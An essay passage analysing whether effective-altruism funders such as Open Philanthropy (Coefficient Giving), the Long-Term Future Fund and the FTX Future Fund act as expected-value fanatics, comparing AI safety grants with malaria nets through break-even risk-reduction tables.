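Open Philanthropy's published reasons for entering the field did not rely on tiny probabilities. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025), now its chief executive, quoted Karnofsky's 2016 view that there was at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. Karnofsky expected the consequences to be mostly good but thought that misuse or a major accident could be catastrophic for the whole world. Berger called this view prescient. But the 10 percent was the chance that the technology would arrive. A donor would also need to know how likely it was to cause a catastrophe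 and how much grants could help.

Staff later made stronger claims about the danger. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy published a guide to its employees' writing about AI, including Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful systems they can by the most straightforward route. In the guide, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

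It was much less certain whether grants could help. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the early funding "felt highly speculative at the time" and that he had at first doubted the work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He changed his mind as AI capabilities kept improving faster than he expected. Faster progress is a good reason to think the problem is urgent, but a weaker reason to think grants can solve it.

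Luke Muehlhauser, who works on the organisation's AI governance grants, tried to correct rumours about them in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog 2024). He said that the team turns down the vast majority of opportunities and that people who guess why are usually wrong. Most of the money, he said, had gone to training people and basic research rather than to advocacy for particular measures, because he was uncertain how large the risk from AI is, which dangers are the most worrying and what would reduce them. He added that grantees often lobby for different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones.

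The grants don't fully reflect what staff believe, because donors have their own preferences. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy, and only later became open to research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Berger acknowledged in 2025 that the spread of grants across causes no longer reflected what the leadership would recommend without constraints. So the absence of a strange project from the list doesn't prove that staff rejected it on principle.

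### The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Smaller funders choose grants in other ways. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, makes many small grants to individuals, often for research or training related to AI risk. Its managers score each application and fund those with a high enough average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. A computer program then divides the money according to their answers. The process deliberately favours projects that one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them merely like.

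Both methods compare the value of extra dollars, as Yudkowsky's rule for choosing between projects does, and neither requires a minimum chance of success. A manager who believed in fanaticism could give a high score to a project with very low odds. The other managers' scores would pull the average down at the Long-Term Future Fund, but an enthusiast would have more influence at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funds rely mainly on the scorers' judgement as a safeguard.

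### Bankman-Fried's repeated gamble

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came closer than any other major donor to publicly accepting the fanatical principle. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that a second Earth really would double the value of the world. Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

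| Rounds played | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | About 1 in 10²⁹ | 7.2 |

Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 percent, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop. If there is no last round, they are certain to lose everything eventually. The sequence works like the devil's offers in Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, but the probability drops far more at each step.

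A fanatic could refuse to play. Fanatics only have to believe that some payoff would be large enough to justify the risk, and they could demand much more than a doubling. Bankman-Fried's answer depended on expected value theory with no upper limit on value, a stronger view that implies fanaticism.

It is difficult to judge how far Bankman-Fried lived by the idea. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. At the trial Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he had talked about being willing to flip a coin if one side would destroy the world and the other would make it more than twice as good. This fits his answer to Cowen. But on most moral views, taking customers' money is wrong whatever the odds, and a careful maximiser would also have counted the harm to the customers and to the causes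 he supported. His crimes are therefore poor evidence against the philosophical thesis, although they show how dangerous it is to let one confident person estimate the odds.

Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, began in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead, who had argued against fanaticism in his thesis, ran it until he and his colleagues resigned during FTX's collapse. The fund's interests included AI safety and preventing pandemics, which Open Philanthropy also funded. So a donor who had accepted the gamble was funding work that people who rejected it could also have chosen to fund.

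### Where the money goes

Berger reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the grants for human health and wellbeing and for farm animals at over $400 million. The figures for AI and biosecurity come from its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

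| Work | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | Over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, plus other grants |

AI and biosecurity together received about $416 million in 2025, roughly two-fifths of the total, and global health and wellbeing received about the same share. Both budgets have since grown greatly and remain similar in size. The shares are approximate because the organisation rounds its totals and may count multi-year commitments.

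Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the increase for global health as a one-off surge in 2026 and 2027, made in the hope that other donors will soon have much more to give. Those donations depend on the value of some very volatile assets, and the organisation thinks they are as likely to greatly exceed its forecast as to be small or never arrive. So it is also taking a risk on malaria nets, though the risk is in the timing rather than in whether the nets work.

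Other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which works on catastrophic and existential risks, directed over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Most of the AI money pays for ordinary research and training. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on tests of what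 AI agents can do, some of which governments and AI companies now use.

Some of these grants began as long shots. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project meant to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, a programme that now trains around 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its former students work full-time on AI safety and security. A speculative grant can therefore build up a profession, which is the intermediate goal, but this outcome does not measure how much the profession has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

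### What a fanatical portfolio would look like

A funder that gave all its money to whatever had the highest expected value, however unlikely the payoff, would have little reason to fund malaria nets. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves a billion lives in expectation, even on their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. That is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 lives the same money would save through GiveWell's charities at $5,000 per life.

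Diminishing returns can't easily close a gap of that size. Suppose the good done by an additional dollar for AI safety halves each time the total budget doubles. Starting from $1 billion, the budget would have to reach about $5 trillion before the last dollar did no more good than a dollar spent on malaria. With the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, the required budget would exceed all the money in the world.

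If Coefficient Giving valued 10¹⁴ future lives and thought that its last dollars for AI safety and for GiveWell did equal good, its 2026 budget would imply a belief that $1 billion of AI grants lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 in 500 million. Staff who believed that would probably not be rushing to spend the money. The organisation's own explanation, that it doesn't let one calculation decide between worldviews, is more natural.

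Staffing and timing could also explain the split. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on the growth of its AI and biosecurity work, while GiveWell can take a large sum with little extra work. Good Ventures also wants to spend quickly. But a maximiser short of staff would save the money for later AI grants, or pay others to make them, rather than accept a five-thousandth of the benefit.

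Some of Open Philanthropy's critics want it to act more like a maximiser of expected value. Dalva, in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, called the extra money for GiveWell a bad decision because he expected AI, biosecurity and several other areas to produce much higher returns over ten years. A commenter on *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* estimated that campaigns for chicken welfare do 680 times as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy's bar required. If that estimate is even roughly right, and benefits to people and chickens can be measured on one scale, an organisation that simply maximised expected value would have moved most of its health budget to chicken welfare.

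Even AI safety might be too conventional for a consistent fanatic, who would have to consider the positronium research in Wilkinson's Dyson's Wager, attempts to create baby universes and, as Shiller pointed out, religious conversion. Coefficient Giving's grantees, by contrast, distribute sickle cell tests, campaign for cage-free eggs and lobby for new housing. Berger wants to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets", and one of his examples of good work is the effort to reduce the danger of mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The subject is unusual, but scientists can investigate it, and the case for the work does not depend on an astronomical payoff.

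A small but revealing example is Coefficient Giving's announcement in October 2026 that it would immediately give any shares it receives from charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy avoids a conflict of interest, since the organisation keeps no financial stake in companies whose work it funds. A fanatic would also want to avoid the conflict, but would send the proceeds to whichever unconnected project had the highest expected value.

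The organisation is not entirely consistent about how it divides money between causes. In *Cost-Effectiveness*, it describes moving money until the last dollar does about equal good everywhere, which requires a common scale. In *Worldview Diversification*, it denies that such a scale exists across worldviews. Berger partly reconciles the two in a letter, writing that the organisation compares returns within causes and only "sometimes" across them. Its leaders also disagree about details. Berger regards GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly valuable form of diversification, while Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, thinks the bar already accounts for their advantages.

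### The break-even point

Someone who ignores future generations can still compare AI safety with malaria nets. GiveWell, in *How we work, #1*, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Assuming extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the probability of extinction by 200,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 40,000.

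The answer depends on what the nets achieve. Coefficient Giving had earlier given a little over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over a decade, and GiveWell estimates that this saved over 100,000 lives. Some of the money went to programmes that mainly improve health or incomes, which makes the cost per life saved look higher. The bar for health grants allows another comparison, in years of healthy life instead of lives.

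| What $1 billion buys in global health | Basis | Risk reduction needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 lives | $4,000 per life, Greaves and MacAskill's figure | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200,000 lives | $5,000 per life, GiveWell's figure | 1 in 40,000 |
| 100,000 lives | Coefficient Giving's past record, rounded | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10 million years of healthy life | Its bar of $100 per year, with 40 years left per person | 1 in 32,000 |

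The break-even point stays within a factor of three. AI safety should be able to reach it slightly more easily as health funding grows, because each additional dollar for health buys less. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its threshold this year from eight times its benchmark to six.

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 falls short on every row. At that probability, the spending saves 80,000 of the people now alive in expectation, two-fifths of what the nets save at $5,000 per life. It matches the nets if 20 billion lives are at stake, so a donor would have to count 12 billion people who do not exist yet. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate the 12 billion would arrive within about 92 years. Greaves and MacAskill place the start of the far future perhaps a hundred years away.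 A donor could therefore accept their example without giving any weight to the far future, as long as she counted the children and grandchildren of people alive now.

It matters more that many of the catastrophes that worry advocates would not kill everyone. Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If a takeover killed nobody in the other cases, $1 billion would have to lower the chance of takeover by 1 in 10,000 to save as many present lives, on average, as the nets. Permanent disempowerment would also be terrible for the survivors, so the required reduction is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 40,000.

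The same division gives the chance each grant would need to match nets at $5,000 per life. These chances are not anyone's estimates of what the grants achieve.

| Grant | Amount | Risk reduction needed on present lives |
|---|---|---|
| MATS's first grant, 2019 | $250,000 | 1 in 160 million |
| An institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Redwood Research | $70 million | About 1 in 570,000 |
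| Resolution | $160 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| AI commitments expected for 2026 | $1 billion | 1 in 40,000 |

Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would refuse the first two grants at these odds, even though they would do as much good in expectation as the nets. The odds are small, but the payoff is not vast, because it consists of the lives of people who already exist.

### Published estimates of risk reduction

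Nobody has measured how much a dollar reduces the risk from AI, so published figures are guesses or assumptions, but converting them to a common unit shows how they compare. Salamon's 2009 claim of eight lives saved per dollar is 40,000 times what GiveWell's charities achieve. At that rate, $1 billion would eliminate the risk entirely, so the claim could only have applied to the first small donations.

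In a more useful illustration from 2015, Wiblin supposed that five people who spent their careers on the problem would together have a 0.03 percent chance of making the difference. If each person costs $200,000 a year for 40 years, the team costs $40 million, and $1 billion pays for 25 such teams. Their combined chances come to about 0.75 percent.

Two other estimates are less hopeful. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's last dollars for long-term risks might achieve roughly one "world saved" per $200 trillion. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley assumed that governments could lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points for about $400 billion.

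| Source | Risk reduction for $1 billion | Present lives saved in expectation | Compared with 200,000 from nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's illustration, with the costs above | About 1 in 130 | 60 million | 300 times as many |
| Break-even point | 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | Equal |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Two-fifths |
| Cotra | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | One-fifth |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1 in 400,000 | 20,000 | One-tenth |

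The figures differ by a factor of about 3,000 and describe different kinds of spending. Wiblin imagined a handful of pioneers, Cotra estimated the effect of a large foundation's last dollars, and Shulman and Thornley considered government programmes against several kinds of catastrophe. The most cautious estimates, which are also the most likely to resemble spending at today's scale, fall below the break-even point. An advocate who claims that AI safety beats malaria nets even without counting future people therefore needs a more optimistic estimate than these, and Coefficient Giving's announcement of over $1 billion for AI in 2026 does not provide one.

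A project can save fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets without being Pascalian, because GiveWell's charities set an unusually high standard. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans would save about 330,000 of them in expectation. If that cost $400 billion, it would come to about $1.2 million per life, and US government agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life. Shulman and Thornley concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophe prevention, even without counting benefits to the far future. A government can therefore have a strong reason to fund work that a donor who cares only about present lives should pass over in favour of malaria nets.

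### Paying for research on fanaticism

Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Global Priorities Institute, which published much of the philosophical work on fanaticism. A critic might take this as a sign that Open Philanthropy accepted fanaticism and wanted scholars to defend it.

Few of the philosophers who wrote the institute's publications endorsed fanaticism, so it is hard to argue that its funder was paying for an endorsement. The funder has also supported hundreds of people who reject fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, according to Muehlhauser, including some who doubt that AI could cause a global catastrophe at all.

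A donor that funds both AI safety and research on whether AI safety deserves priority still has an interest in the answer, and it can influence a young field by choosing which questions to fund. People who find longtermism absurd are also less likely to apply for jobs at an institute devoted to global priorities. This selection could make the arguments for fanaticism look more popular among philosophers than they are, even if nobody asked a researcher for a particular conclusion.

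What a funder does with research is better evidence of its views than the grant itself. Wilkinson's arguments had been available for years when Coefficient Giving published its current rules, but it still refused to put all its money on the option with the highest expected value. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. By comparison, governments that fund research on nuclear weapons often do want to use the findings.
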